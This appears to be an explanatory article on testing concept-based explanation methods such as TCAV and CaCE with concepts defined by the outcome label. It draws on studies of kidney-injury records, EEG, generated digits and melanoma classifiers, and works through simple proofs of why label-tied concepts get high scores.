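# Testing explanation methods with concepts defined by the outcome label

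## What is a concept-based explanation, and when is a concept circular?

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's behaviour in terms of familiar ideas, such as "stripes", "red" or "kidney injury". Many other methods explain it in terms of the raw input. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels that most strongly affect the model's output. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a faithful saliency map shows only where the model responded, not what it responded to. A doctor looking at a highlighted patch on a retina scan still does not know whether the model responded to a damaged vessel or a smudge on the lens. With a concept-based method, someone names an idea and the method returns a number for how much that idea matters to a given prediction.

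Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) quotes one definition on which concepts are human-interpretable features that are important for the model's decisions. This definition is awkward for testing an explanation method, because it makes every concept important before the test begins. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines a concept more loosely, as a distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a word for it. The definition that matters most in practice is cruder and treats a concept as a set of examples. It comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method on which much of this literature builds. On this definition, "curly" is whatever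 a set of pictures of curly hair has in common. One of the paper's tests used just 30 pictures per concept, collected from an image search engine. Much depends on how the analyst chooses the examples.

### From examples to a direction

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below and computes a new list, called the layer's activations. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixels and the last holds a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The network converts the logits into probabilities, and the higher the zebra logit is above the others, the higher the probability of "zebra". The gradient of a logit at a given layer lists, for each activation in that layer, how fast the logit would rise or fall if that activation increased slightly.

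We can treat a layer's activations as coordinates. If a layer has 1,000 activations, each picture is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and we hope that "more striped" corresponds to a direction in that space.

To look for the direction, an analyst who follows Kim and colleagues gathers photographs of striped things and a set of control examples, typically random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier on them. The classifier looks for a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with the striped points on one side and the control points on the other. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side. Moving a picture's activations along the arrow raises the classifier's score for "striped". Much of the method's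 appeal is that it doesn't require retraining or altering the network.

Another method, the simplest in *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026), subtracts the average activations of the control examples from those of the concept examples. All these methods produce a vector for any two sets of inputs, even if the sets don't represent a meaningful concept, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test that repeats the procedure with fresh random examples.

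A CAV that looks sensible can still encode more than the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. For example, a CAV that the analyst has named "striped" may encode both stripes and redness, and any score for stripes then includes a hidden effect of red. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, warn that a CAV can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of control examples. Suppose the striped examples are mostly close-ups of fabric. If the controls are random photographs, the CAV may point partly towards "close-up of fabric". It is more likely to represent stripes if the controls are dotted and meshed fabrics, because both sets are then close-ups of fabric.

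### The TCAV score

Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ on an input $x$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, from that layer up to the logit of class $k$. Let $v_C$ be the CAV of concept $C$ at that layer, scaled to length one. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept, on that one input, as

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$$

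The sensitivity is the dot product of the class logit's gradient and the CAV, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move a tiny step in the direction of the CAV. For example, if a layer has only two activations, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for a zebra photograph is (2, −1), then the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. For another photograph the gradient might be (−1, 0.5), which gives a sensitivity of −0.2, and the same step would lower the logit.

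That is a fact about single pictures. To get a number for a whole class, Kim and colleagues count. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), yields

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in class } k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of inputs in class } k}$$

If 80 of 100 zebra images have positive sensitivity to stripes, the TCAV score is 0.8.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity to the concept, not on its size. If stripes raise the logit on 80 of 100 images, the score is 0.8 whether they raise it slightly or enough to decide the prediction. Schnoor, Said and colleagues read scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence, scores near 0.5 as neutral and scores near 0 as mostly negative. They also note that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "not positive", so a concept with no effect scores 0, just like one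 that always counts against the class. When the true influence is close to zero, the sign for each image is nearly random, and they show that collecting more examples can stabilize the CAV without stabilizing the signs.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that the analyst has found the main concept behind a prediction. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) observe in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that TCAV shows only whether a concept is related to the prediction. The analyst may test several concepts that are each mildly related to it and leave out the one that drives it.

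### Readable, present, used

Finding stripes in a network's activations with a classifier does not show that the network relies on stripes. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) adapted TCAV to hospital data in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*. They distinguish three claims and measure each differently.

One claim is that the network encodes the concept, meaning that the concept can be read from the activations. The evidence is the linear classifier's accuracy on examples outside its training set. A small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations is called a probe, and the classifier behind a CAV is a probe put to a further use. Nicolson and colleagues give 80 to 95% as the usual accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to read at every layer of the image networks they studied, while accuracy for objects rose in the higher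 layers. Low accuracy is harder to interpret than high accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the activations may contain the information in a form that a flat boundary cannot pick out.

Another claim is that the concept is present in this particular input. For this claim, Mincu and colleagues measure how closely the input's activations line up with the CAV. Kim and colleagues had used the same kind of measure to rank pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" concept, and the top three were pinstripes.

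The remaining claim is that the model uses the concept, meaning that its output changes when the concept changes and everything else stays fixed. Conceptual sensitivity is meant to test this claim.

Neither of the other two claims implies that the model uses the concept. Mincu and colleagues write that the presence of a concept does not guarantee that the model relies on it for its prediction. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about probes, explaining that a layer can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Their survey lists "the model uses P" among the conclusions that nobody should draw from a probe alone. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this warning to work by Hewitt and Liang in 2019.

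*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that a probe's accuracy on a set of activations can be a poor guide to whether those activations affect the model's answer. Huang and Chang trained an image model to count squares and rectangles in simple artificial pictures, then trained probes to read the count from the activations at the spots where an object stood. In the final layers, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, but overwriting those activations with ones copied from a picture with a different number of objects did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the same overwriting could change the answer from one to two. These results come from one small model on toy pictures, with 20 pairs of pictures for the overwriting tests, so they don't indicate how common the mismatch is in larger networks.

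Saying that a concept-based method "works" should mean that it identifies which concepts a model uses. People ask for an explanation to learn what drives a prediction, and a plain probe is already a simpler way to find out which concepts can be read from the model. A working method must report an effect for a concept the model uses and no effect for one it ignores, even if the ignored concept is easy to read.

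Researchers disagree about whether TCAV can meet that standard. Schnoor, Said and colleagues treat classifier accuracy as the test of whether the network encodes a concept, and sensitivity as the test of whether it uses the concept. Barez and colleagues put CAVs among the methods that in general provide no causal evidence. Part of the disagreement is about what a small push to the activations along the CAV changes. The push does change the logit at the rate given by the gradient, but it amounts to "more stripes, all else equal" only if the CAV represents stripes and nothing else, which the probe that produced it doesn't guarantee.

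### Circular concepts

To test whether a method correctly identifies the concepts a model uses, we need a case where the right answer is known. For most concepts, we don't know the answer beforehand. We want an explanation precisely because we can't say, for example, whether a given network uses stripes to recognise zebras. One option is to pick a concept so close to the outcome that any competent model must respond to it. The outcome is the label, the answer attached to each training example that the model learns to predict. A concept is circular if the analyst picks its examples by that label, or by the measurement that defines the label.

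Concepts can be circular to different degrees. In the most extreme case, the concept is identical to the label. For example, an analyst might test whether the concept "spam" matters to a spam filter, using the contents of the spam folder as concept examples. Kim and colleagues did something close to this in a controlled experiment on captioned pictures, where they built "image" CAVs for classes such as cab and cucumber from each class's own images.

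A concept is less directly circular when it is built from the same measurement as the label. Suppose a school's model predicts which pupils will pass an exam, with a pass mark of 50, and an analyst tests the concept "distinction", meaning 70 marks or more in that exam. Pupils with distinctions are only some of those who pass, but the same exam mark determines both groups. Mincu and colleagues deliberately used a kidney-injury concept based on the same blood test as their label, and they call it "purposefully circular".

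In the next grade, the concept is a fixed function of the label. Suppose a supermarket's model identifies fruit from photographs, and the concept "yellow" comes from a lookup table that assigns yes to every banana and no to every plum. A green banana then counts as yellow. A standard dataset in the field has the same structure. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and crowdworkers marked each photograph for attributes such as wing colour. Because these marks were noisy, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are marked as having black wings, every crow is then marked that way.

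Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model can therefore reach 100% accuracy on the concepts by recognising the species and looking up its labels, without any evidence from the wing. They also compared the voted labels with the original marks for each photograph and found that the two agreed on only about 82% of the pairs of image and concept. Some of the disagreements are errors by the crowdworkers. Doubtful marks explain little of the gap, because agreement rises only to about 84% for the marks that the workers rated as definite. In much of the rest, the wing or tail is out of sight, or the individual bird differs from its species.

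This grade is looser than the first in that the label determines the concept but not necessarily the other way around, since lemons are yellow too.

The last grade consists of concepts that are only correlated with the label. Suppose a model predicts from street photographs whether it is raining, and an analyst tests the concept "umbrella" with umbrella pictures collected without regard to the weather. In a real case from Kim and colleagues, TCAV found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image network, although "female" was not one of the network's class labels. Such a concept is usually called confounded. It is not circular, because the label played no part in choosing its examples. In this grade, unlike the others, whether the model uses the concept is an open question. The rain model may rely on umbrellas or only on wet tarmac, and a working explanation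 method would be able to distinguish the two.

An explanation method's result is much easier to predict when the concept is circular. If a method gives "spam" a high score for a working spam filter, the score is correct. But someone could reach the same conclusion from a list of emails and their labels, without examining the filter, because the concept and the label always occur together in that list. Label recovery means scoring a concept by its association with the label in the data, regardless of what the model does with the concept. Because label recovery would also give a circular concept a high score, such a score may not show that an explanation method works.

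## How have researchers used the outcome itself as a test concept?

When researchers test an explanation method on a concept defined by the outcome label, they usually do so deliberately, before trying concepts for which they don't know the right answer. The most detailed example comes from intensive care.

### Kidney injury in hospital records

Mincu and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive-care records. After they removed children, the dataset covered 47,296 patients. The network processes each hospital stay's lab results, vital signs and prescriptions hour by hour, and carries an internal state from one hour to the next. Every hour it predicts whether the patient will develop acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. Doctors grade AKI from stage 1 to stage 3, largely by the rise in creatinine,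 a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Given one hour that was followed by AKI and one that wasn't, the network assigned the higher risk to the first about 80% of the time.

The team defined the "AKI" concept with the same creatinine rule that defines the label. The concept group was 81 admissions in which the patient started with normal kidney function and later reached stage 2. The control group was 80 admissions with no recorded AKI and at least one normal creatinine result. The concept is slightly narrower than the label, which also counts stage 1, but everyone in the concept group had the outcome and nobody in the control group did.

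The groups might also differ in ways unrelated to kidneys. If the AKI patients were older, the CAV could partly encode age. The team matched the groups on age, gender, length of stay, time from admission to AKI, and whether the patient died in hospital. They put these variables on a common scale and used an assignment algorithm to pick the control patients who minimized the total distance between the groups. Control patients have no time of AKI, so the team picked a random hour instead. Matching can remove a difference in age but not the difference in outcome, because the team used the outcome to choose the groups.

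Time adds a complication that photographs don't have. A photograph produces one set of activations per layer, while a hospital stay produces one for every hour, and someone has to decide which hours represent "AKI". Mincu and colleagues tried three ways of building the CAV:

- from the activations at the hour of AKI alone;
- from the activations at several hours in the last 12 or 24 hours before AKI, as separate examples;
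- from the activations at the hour of AKI minus those at an earlier hour.

All of them produced classifiers that beat chance accuracy, which the team estimated by repeatedly shuffling the concept and control labels. Accuracy on held-out examples ranged from 75% to 91% and was highest in the lowest layer.

The team then measured conceptual sensitivity, using the CAV from the last 24 hours. The sensitivity was strictly positive for the samples and time points they considered, so a small step towards "AKI" raised the predicted risk. They wrote that this was "expected due to the circularity in the definition of this concept".

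This result is unsurprising because creatinine, the measurement behind both the concept and the label, is one of the network's inputs. Other methods had already indicated that the network responds to it. When the team ranked single inputs by importance, using two methods that don't involve concepts, the top-15 lists had little in common except creatinine and urea nitrogen, another waste product that builds up when kidneys fail.

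### Three clinical concepts without a known answer

The same team tested three concepts that weren't circular: NSAID exposure, antibiotics, and the patient's sex. NSAIDs (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs) are common painkillers that can harm the kidneys. Antibiotics were a stand-in for serious infection, which is also a risk factor for AKI. The accuracies below are for CAVs built from the last 24 hours before AKI, across the network's three layers.

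| Concept | Concept group | Control group | CAV accuracy | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKI | Normal kidneys, then stage 2 AKI | No AKI | 76–89% | Strictly positive |
| NSAIDs | AKI after an NSAID | AKI without an NSAID | 60–80% | Small effect, unclear pattern |
| Antibiotics | AKI after an antibiotic | AKI without an antibiotic | 61–65% | Some influence |
| Sex | Women with AKI | Men with AKI | 49–51% | No significant CAV to test |

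The first row differs from the other three in more than its circularity. In the other three, every patient in both groups went on to develop AKI. The team chose the groups this way so that the NSAID concept would capture what is particular to NSAIDs and not kidney injury in general. This also makes classification harder, because the most obvious difference between hospital patients, whether their kidneys are failing, no longer helps tell the groups apart.

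The NSAID result is hard to interpret. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the CAV may not properly represent NSAIDs, or that the network may hardly rely on them. The positive result for AKI doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. Nobody knows how large the effect should have been either, because the records don't show whether the drug caused the injury in any given patient.

The team included sex because an earlier AKI model with the same design had performed worse on women. Sex was not an input to the network in this study, though a network might infer it from other values. No time window produced a significant CAV. The network may not encode sex, but the patients may also have been too varied, or the window may have missed the hours in which men and women differ. The authors caution that a non-significant CAV doesn't show that the model ignores the concept.

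### What the kidney concept did reveal

The circular concept was useful for comparing the ways of building a CAV. On held-out examples, the CAV from the hour of AKI alone performed best, with 81 to 91% accuracy. The team then applied each classifier to every hour of other patients' stays. For patients in the concept group, accuracy fell to about 30% with the CAV from the hour of AKI and about 40% with the CAV from the difference between two hours. The CAV from the last 24 hours performed best on this second test.

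Mincu and colleagues think the two weaker CAVs may have overfitted to one point in time. The classifiers still did well on new patients at the hours they were trained on, so what they had learned carried over to other people but not to other times.

Part of the drop probably comes from how the team scored this test. They didn't know when each patient's kidneys began to fail, so they counted every hour of a concept patient's stay as "AKI", including the hours when the patient was still well. A classifier that correctly found no sign of AKI on the first day would have received a lower score for it. But all the CAVs were scored the same way, and some performed much better than others.

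A similar drop would have been much harder to interpret for NSAIDs, because a poor score might only mean that the network had little information about the drug. The team could be fairly sure that the network had information about AKI, so a poor score there pointed to a problem with the CAV. They then used the 24-hour window for the NSAID and antibiotic concepts too.

The authors warn that a user "might be tuning the CAV building until a concept surfaces". Someone who expects antibiotics to matter can keep changing the patients, hours or layer until the test gives that result. The team partly guarded against this by testing antibiotics with a window it had already chosen using a different concept. The protection is only partial because the best window for detecting AKI may be a bad one for a drug taken several days earlier. The authors also warn that an overlooked confounder could produce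 a significant CAV by itself.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how much of a CAV can come from features that accompany its concept. For each of 148 concepts in photographs, they trained an ordinary classifier and collected pictures that it wrongly flagged, such as pictures without a horse that it classified as containing one. They then trained a second classifier to recognise these false positives. Although the second classifier was trained without any examples of the concept, it identified the concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' CAVs also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Much of a "horse" CAV's accuracy could therefore come from things that often appear with horses, such as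 fields and fences.

### Left fists and right fists

In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) applied TCAV to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They took a network that other researchers had pre-trained on unlabelled EEG and fine-tuned it to tell whether a person was closing (or imagining closing) the left fist or the right. The data came from 105 people and were split into four-second windows. The network's balanced accuracy was 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

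For the class "left fist", the team built one concept from the left-fist recordings and another from the right-fist recordings. These concepts are circular in the most direct way, since the team chose the examples by label alone. The random examples came from a hospital's EEG archive and were mostly recordings of people at rest. The team computed TCAV scores at five points in the network, using 50 random sets. Their scores clearly weren't normally distributed, so they replaced Kim and colleagues' significance test with one that doesn't assume normality. They also applied a strict correction for running many tests.

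The left-fist concept was significantly positive and the right-fist concept was significantly negative. Madsen and colleagues take this to confirm that TCAV can be applied to EEG data and to their network.

The two results together are more informative than the left-fist result alone. Both sets of fist recordings differ from the random ones in ways unrelated to left and right. They come from a different dataset, and the people in them were responding to a cue on a screen. If the CAVs had captured only those differences, both concepts would have pushed the score in the same direction. The signs were opposite, so the CAVs must have captured something that separates left from right. But label recovery would also give opposite signs, so the two results can't show that the network uses what the CAVs captured.

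The other sanity checks in this paper didn't use the class labels to choose examples. One relied on the fact that each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, so a left-fist movement should affect the two halves differently. The team took resting recordings, estimated which brain areas produced the signals, and built concepts for strong activity in the left and the right hemisphere in the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles per second). The scores indicated that several layers respond to the difference between the hemispheres. In a follow-up with smaller brain areas, the concept for the right hemisphere's motor and sensory areas was significantly positive throughout the network. The same areas in the left hemisphere were either negative or not significant, and the primary visual cortex had no significant effect on either side.

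This is better evidence than the fist concepts provide, because the network could have failed to show the pattern. But it isn't fully independent of the fist data. The team chose its method for deciding which brain area stands out in a given window after testing how well several methods brought out left-right differences in the fist recordings. This resembles the tuning that Mincu and colleagues warn about, but it is milder because the choice depended on the recordings and not on the TCAV scores.

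The remaining check used eye movements, which contaminate EEG signals. This concept counted against "left fist". The authors point out that this doesn't mean eye movements count in favour of "right fist". The TCAV score covers only the left-fist recordings, and the contamination may make both fist movements harder to recognise.

### The label as a concept in generated images

Several years earlier, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, had used the label as a concept to check a different kind of method. The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the average change in a model's output when a concept is switched on or off and all else stays fixed. For a classifier $f$, an image $I$ and a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0),

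$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

The *do* means that someone sets the concept, rather than selecting images that already have it. If photographs of bicycles often contain cars, selecting photographs with cars also selects many with bicycles. Adding a car to a photograph and changing nothing else avoids this problem.

Editing photographs this cleanly is usually impossible, so the team trained a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of generative model, to produce the images. The VAE takes a class label, a concept value and a set of numbers that fix the rest of the picture. The team runs it twice, changing only the concept value, to get a pair of images that should differ only in the concept. The classifier then scores both. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the VAE. If switching "car" on also tends to add a bicycle, the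 estimate mixes the effects of the two. Goyal and colleagues say that no statistical test can rule this out, so they propose two diagnostics.

In the "positive effect" test, the concept is the label itself. A reasonably good digit classifier has to change its answer when a 3 becomes a 7, so this test is a positive control, where a working method must report an effect. An estimate near zero would suggest that the VAE hasn't learned how labels relate to images. The "null effect" test uses a random dummy concept that each image has with probability 0.5, whatever its class. A working method must report no effect for this concept, which makes the test a negative control.

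The team ran both tests on a version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which the digits are coloured. The classifier outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit, and for this dataset the team reported the average size of the change across all ten. That puts a surprisingly low ceiling on the score. Suppose the classifier is completely certain that an image shows a 3, and equally certain that its altered version shows a 7. The probability of "3" falls from 1 to 0, the probability of "7" rises from 0 to 1, and the other eight stay at 0. The average change is

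$$\frac{|0-1| + |1-0| + 8 \times 0}{10} = 0.2$$

The measured effect of the label was 0.152, about three quarters of the maximum possible for any change of digit, and the effect of the dummy was 0.003. Goyal and colleagues conclude that their VAE passes both tests.

The team expected the label's effect to be close to 0.2 but set no pass mark, so whether 0.152 is close enough is a matter of judgement. The shortfall might come from generated digits that aren't quite convincing or from a classifier that is sometimes unsure, and a single average doesn't show which. The label's effect was well above the true effect of changing a digit's colour on this dataset, which was between 0.058 and 0.094, depending on how closely the team had tied colours to digits.

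The paper also labels the 0.152 as a "ground truth" value, although it otherwise uses that term only for effects measured by editing the images directly. But the conclusion about the VAE makes sense only if the VAE produced the images.

Each test catches some failures that the other misses. A method that reports a large effect for every concept would fail on the dummy, and one that reports no effect for any concept would fail on the label. But label recovery would pass both tests, because it would give the label a high score and the dummy, which is unrelated to the label, a score near zero.

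### What each team wanted from the check

The three teams used the outcome as a concept to test different things. Mincu and colleagues call theirs a sanity check and say they ran it to see how their approach "scales to real-world problems". They had already tried the approach on synthetic time series with a known answer, and wanted to know whether it would still give sensible results on messy records with tens of thousands of inputs. Madsen and colleagues wanted to verify that TCAV and their way of building concepts worked as intended on a type of data where nobody had tried TCAV. Goyal and colleagues were testing the VAE.

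Goyal and colleagues are also the only ones to explain what the check can show. They write that passing it "does not mean that the estimated CaCE is correct", whereas failing it suggests that the estimate is probably substantially wrong. The other two teams do not give this warning about their circular concepts, although Mincu and colleagues do point out the circularity.

Only Goyal and colleagues paired the outcome with a concept that had to score zero. The sex concept in the kidney study and the visual cortex concept in the EEG study somewhat resemble negative controls, but neither team knew beforehand whether its network used the concept. A low score was plausible in both cases, but a high one wouldn't have proved the method wrong.

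### Uses in 2026

Researchers still use the outcome as a test concept, often in looser forms. Some use it to grade concepts that an algorithm has found without human guidance. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) examines 479 such concepts in a network trained to predict deaths in MIMIC-III, comparing the odds of death when each concept is active and when it isn't. The difference was statistically significant for 385 concepts, of which 223 were associated with higher odds of death and 162 with lower odds. This is a very simple form of label recovery, because the test needs only the concept's activity and the record of who died.

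Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, present a circular result as a discovery rather than a sanity check. They sorted 8,617 hospital discharge summaries by main diagnosis into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. For each chapter, they computed a direction in a language model's activations that separates its summaries from the rest. They then gave the model other summaries, asked it to name the chapter, and added the direction for the correct chapter to its activations. The probability of the correct answer rose in all 11 models, by between 0.001 and 0.078, though the margin of error included zero for two of them. They conclude that the models causally use these concepts.

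We would expect some rise because the same chapter labels define both the directions and the task, so the case for a real effect depends on the controls. The researchers repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, added the direction for a wrong chapter, and added random directions of the same size. They also tried the direction that most directly raises the probability of the answer letter. After they subtracted the effect of random directions, a gain remained in nine of the 11 models.

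To test explanation methods for networks that detect skin cancer, using concepts from a dermatologists' checklist, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained new networks with a concept as the label, rather than choosing a concept to match a network's label. They describe this in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. If a network has learned to separate strongly pigmented images from weakly pigmented ones, "pigmentation" should be the right explanation.

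One of these networks had "blue-whitish veil", a hazy discolouration, as its label. TCAV passed the test by giving veil the highest score. But veil is rare, and an automatic labeller rated only 41 of the 33,126 images at 0.5 or more out of 1. The images with the highest and lowest ratings therefore differed little in veil (0.33 standard deviations) but a lot in visible blood vessels (1.22) and pigment network (1.12, in the opposite direction), so the network had probably learned mostly from those two features. When the team altered the images with a generative model, changes in blood vessels and in pigmentation each moved the network's output by 4.9 logits, while changes in veil moved it by only 1.2. The veil figure is rough because the generative model was poor at changing veil alone.

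Rahman and colleagues call TCAV's pass circular because the concept examples and the network's training labels came from the same automatic ratings, so both also reflected anything correlated with those ratings. They then trained 16 more networks on pairs of images that differed strongly in one concept and very little in the other six. TCAV found the right concept in 11 of the networks, and the method based on altered images found it in all 16.

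## Why does a concept tied to the label score so high?

We can prove that TCAV gives the label a perfect score in a simplified last layer. The same argument applies to concepts that only occur alongside the label, including some that the network doesn't use. The proof is an illustration, because real activations don't follow its assumptions exactly. Relaxing those assumptions shows where the check can fail.

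### The label as its own concept

Suppose a network has two classes and a single output, the logit of class 1, which it computes as $w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of its last-layer activations $x$ plus a constant $b$. Suppose also that the activations of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. The clouds have different centres but the same covariance matrix $S$, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Let $d$ be the centre of class 1 minus the centre of class 0.

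The best output weights are proportional to $S^{-1}d$, a standard result in statistics. These weights rely less on noisy activations and use one activation to cancel noise in another.

Now treat "class 1" as a concept, with class 0 as the controls, and use the difference of means as the CAV. With enough examples, the CAV is $d$. The logit is a weighted sum, so its gradient is $w$ for every input. Up to a positive scale factor, the conceptual sensitivity is

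$$w \cdot d = d^{\top} S^{-1} d$$

This is positive whenever the two centres differ, because $S$ is a covariance matrix with some noise in every direction. Every input in class 1 then has the same positive sensitivity, so the TCAV score is exactly 1.

For example, suppose two activations each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and $d$ is (2, 0). The best weights are about (2.67, −1.33). The second activation has the same average in both classes, but subtracting some of it removes noise that it shares with the first. The sensitivity is 2.67 × 2 − 1.33 × 0 = 5.33.

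The clouds don't have to be Gaussian. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved that if a linear predictor does better than the best constant guess, its weights have a positive dot product with the difference of class means. This holds for nearly all the loss functions that people use to train classifiers. The proof relies on a simple identity:

$$w \cdot (\text{mean of concept activations} - \text{mean of control activations}) = \text{mean logit on concept examples} - \text{mean logit on controls}$$

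In a linear last layer, sensitivity to a mean-difference CAV is positive exactly when the network gives the concept examples a higher average logit than the controls. One could check this difference by running both sets through the network and comparing their average logits, without a CAV or a gradient. Goyal and colleagues use almost the same quantity, with prediction scores in place of logits, as a deliberately non-causal baseline.

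### A concept that only accompanies the label

Suppose the last layer of the model that predicts rain from street photographs doesn't encode the concept "umbrella" at all. Among rainy photographs, the activations have the same distribution with or without an umbrella, and the same is true among dry ones. Umbrellas are still more common in the rain.

The umbrella photographs are a mixture of rainy and dry ones, so their average activation lies on the line between the two class centres. The photographs without umbrellas have an average on the same line, but closer to the dry centre. Writing $Y=1$ for rain and $C=1$ for an umbrella, the difference between the averages is

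$$\left[P(Y=1 \mid C=1) - P(Y=1 \mid C=0)\right] d$$

Suppose half the photographs are rainy, and umbrellas appear in 60% of the rainy ones and 40% of the dry ones. Then 60% of the umbrella photographs are rainy, compared with 40% of the others, and the umbrella CAV is $0.2d$, which points the same way as the CAV for rain. The sensitivity is $0.2\,d^{\top}S^{-1}d$, which is positive for every input, so the TCAV score is still 1 in the limit of many examples.

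A probe's accuracy would give some warning in this case, because no classifier could recognise umbrellas from these activations more than 60% of the time. But with a 90/10 split the limit would be 90%, well within the range that Nicolson and colleagues describe as usual for a CAV. A concept that the layer doesn't encode separately could then look well encoded.

### A colour that the network ignores

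A layer may also encode the accompanying concept separately, without the output using it. For example, a network might classify coloured bars as vertical or horizontal and have two activations in its last layer. The first averages +1 for vertical bars and −1 for horizontal ones, and the second averages +1 for green bars and −1 for red ones. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, with most vertical bars green and most horizontal bars red.

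Let the output weights be (2, 0). The network then doesn't use colour, because repainting a bar changes only the second activation, which has a weight of zero, and therefore leaves the logit unchanged.

The CAV for "green" nevertheless includes orientation, because 90% of green bars are vertical:

| | First activation (orientation) | Second activation (colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Average for green bars | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 1 |
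| Average for red bars | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 | −1 |
| Difference | 1.6 | 2 |

The dot product of the colour vector (1.6, 2) and the weights (2, 0) is 3.2. It is positive for every input, so the TCAV score for colour is 1, although changing colour alone does not change the model's output.

We chose the weights in this example rather than learning them from data. If orientation were noisy, a network trained on these bars could improve its predictions by using colour too. But in a coloured-bars experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a trained network learned to ignore colour, and TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0.

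Overlapping CAVs also arise with ordinary photographs. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) computed mean-difference CAVs for 40 attributes of celebrity faces. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", had similar CAVs, while those that rarely do, such as "mustache" and "makeup", had CAVs pointing in roughly opposite directions. If a network used only one attribute of such a pair, TCAV could report an effect for both.

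### How much of this comes from counting signs?

The sensitivities above are positive regardless of how TCAV combines them. TCAV then counts only their signs, so a concept weakly associated with the label can get the same score as the label itself.

Using magnitudes instead, an option Kim and colleagues mention, wouldn't necessarily solve this. Once the CAVs are scaled to length one, 0.2$d$ and $d$ are the same vector, so umbrellas would still tie with rain. In the bars example, the label's CAV is (2, 1.6), which is as long as colour's CAV and gives a sensitivity of 4. A score based on magnitude would therefore rate colour 80% as important as the label, when the correct figure is zero.

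The α-TCAV method of Schnoor, Said and colleagues replaces each yes-or-no vote with a graded one, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. In the version they consider most principled, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the sampling noise in the CAV. This makes borderline scores more stable. But the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows, so the vote for any positive sensitivity, however small, approaches 1.

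### Fitting a classifier instead of subtracting means

Taking the CAV from a trained linear classifier changes little for the label. On the Gaussian clouds, the best linear classifier and the network's output both have weights proportional to $S^{-1}d$. The CAV therefore points in the same direction as the output weights, and their dot product is positive. The classifier for umbrellas also points along $S^{-1}d$, because the activations contain no other information that would help it identify them.

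For the coloured bars, fitting a classifier helps considerably. Suppose each activation has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The colour activation is then an almost perfect guide to colour, so a standard linear classifier gives little weight to orientation. Its CAV is roughly (0.02, 1), compared with (0.8, 1) for the difference of means. With both CAVs scaled to length one, the sensitivity falls from 1.25 to 0.04, which is nearly correct. But the TCAV score is still completely wrong. It counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and these are positive for every input, so the score is still 1.

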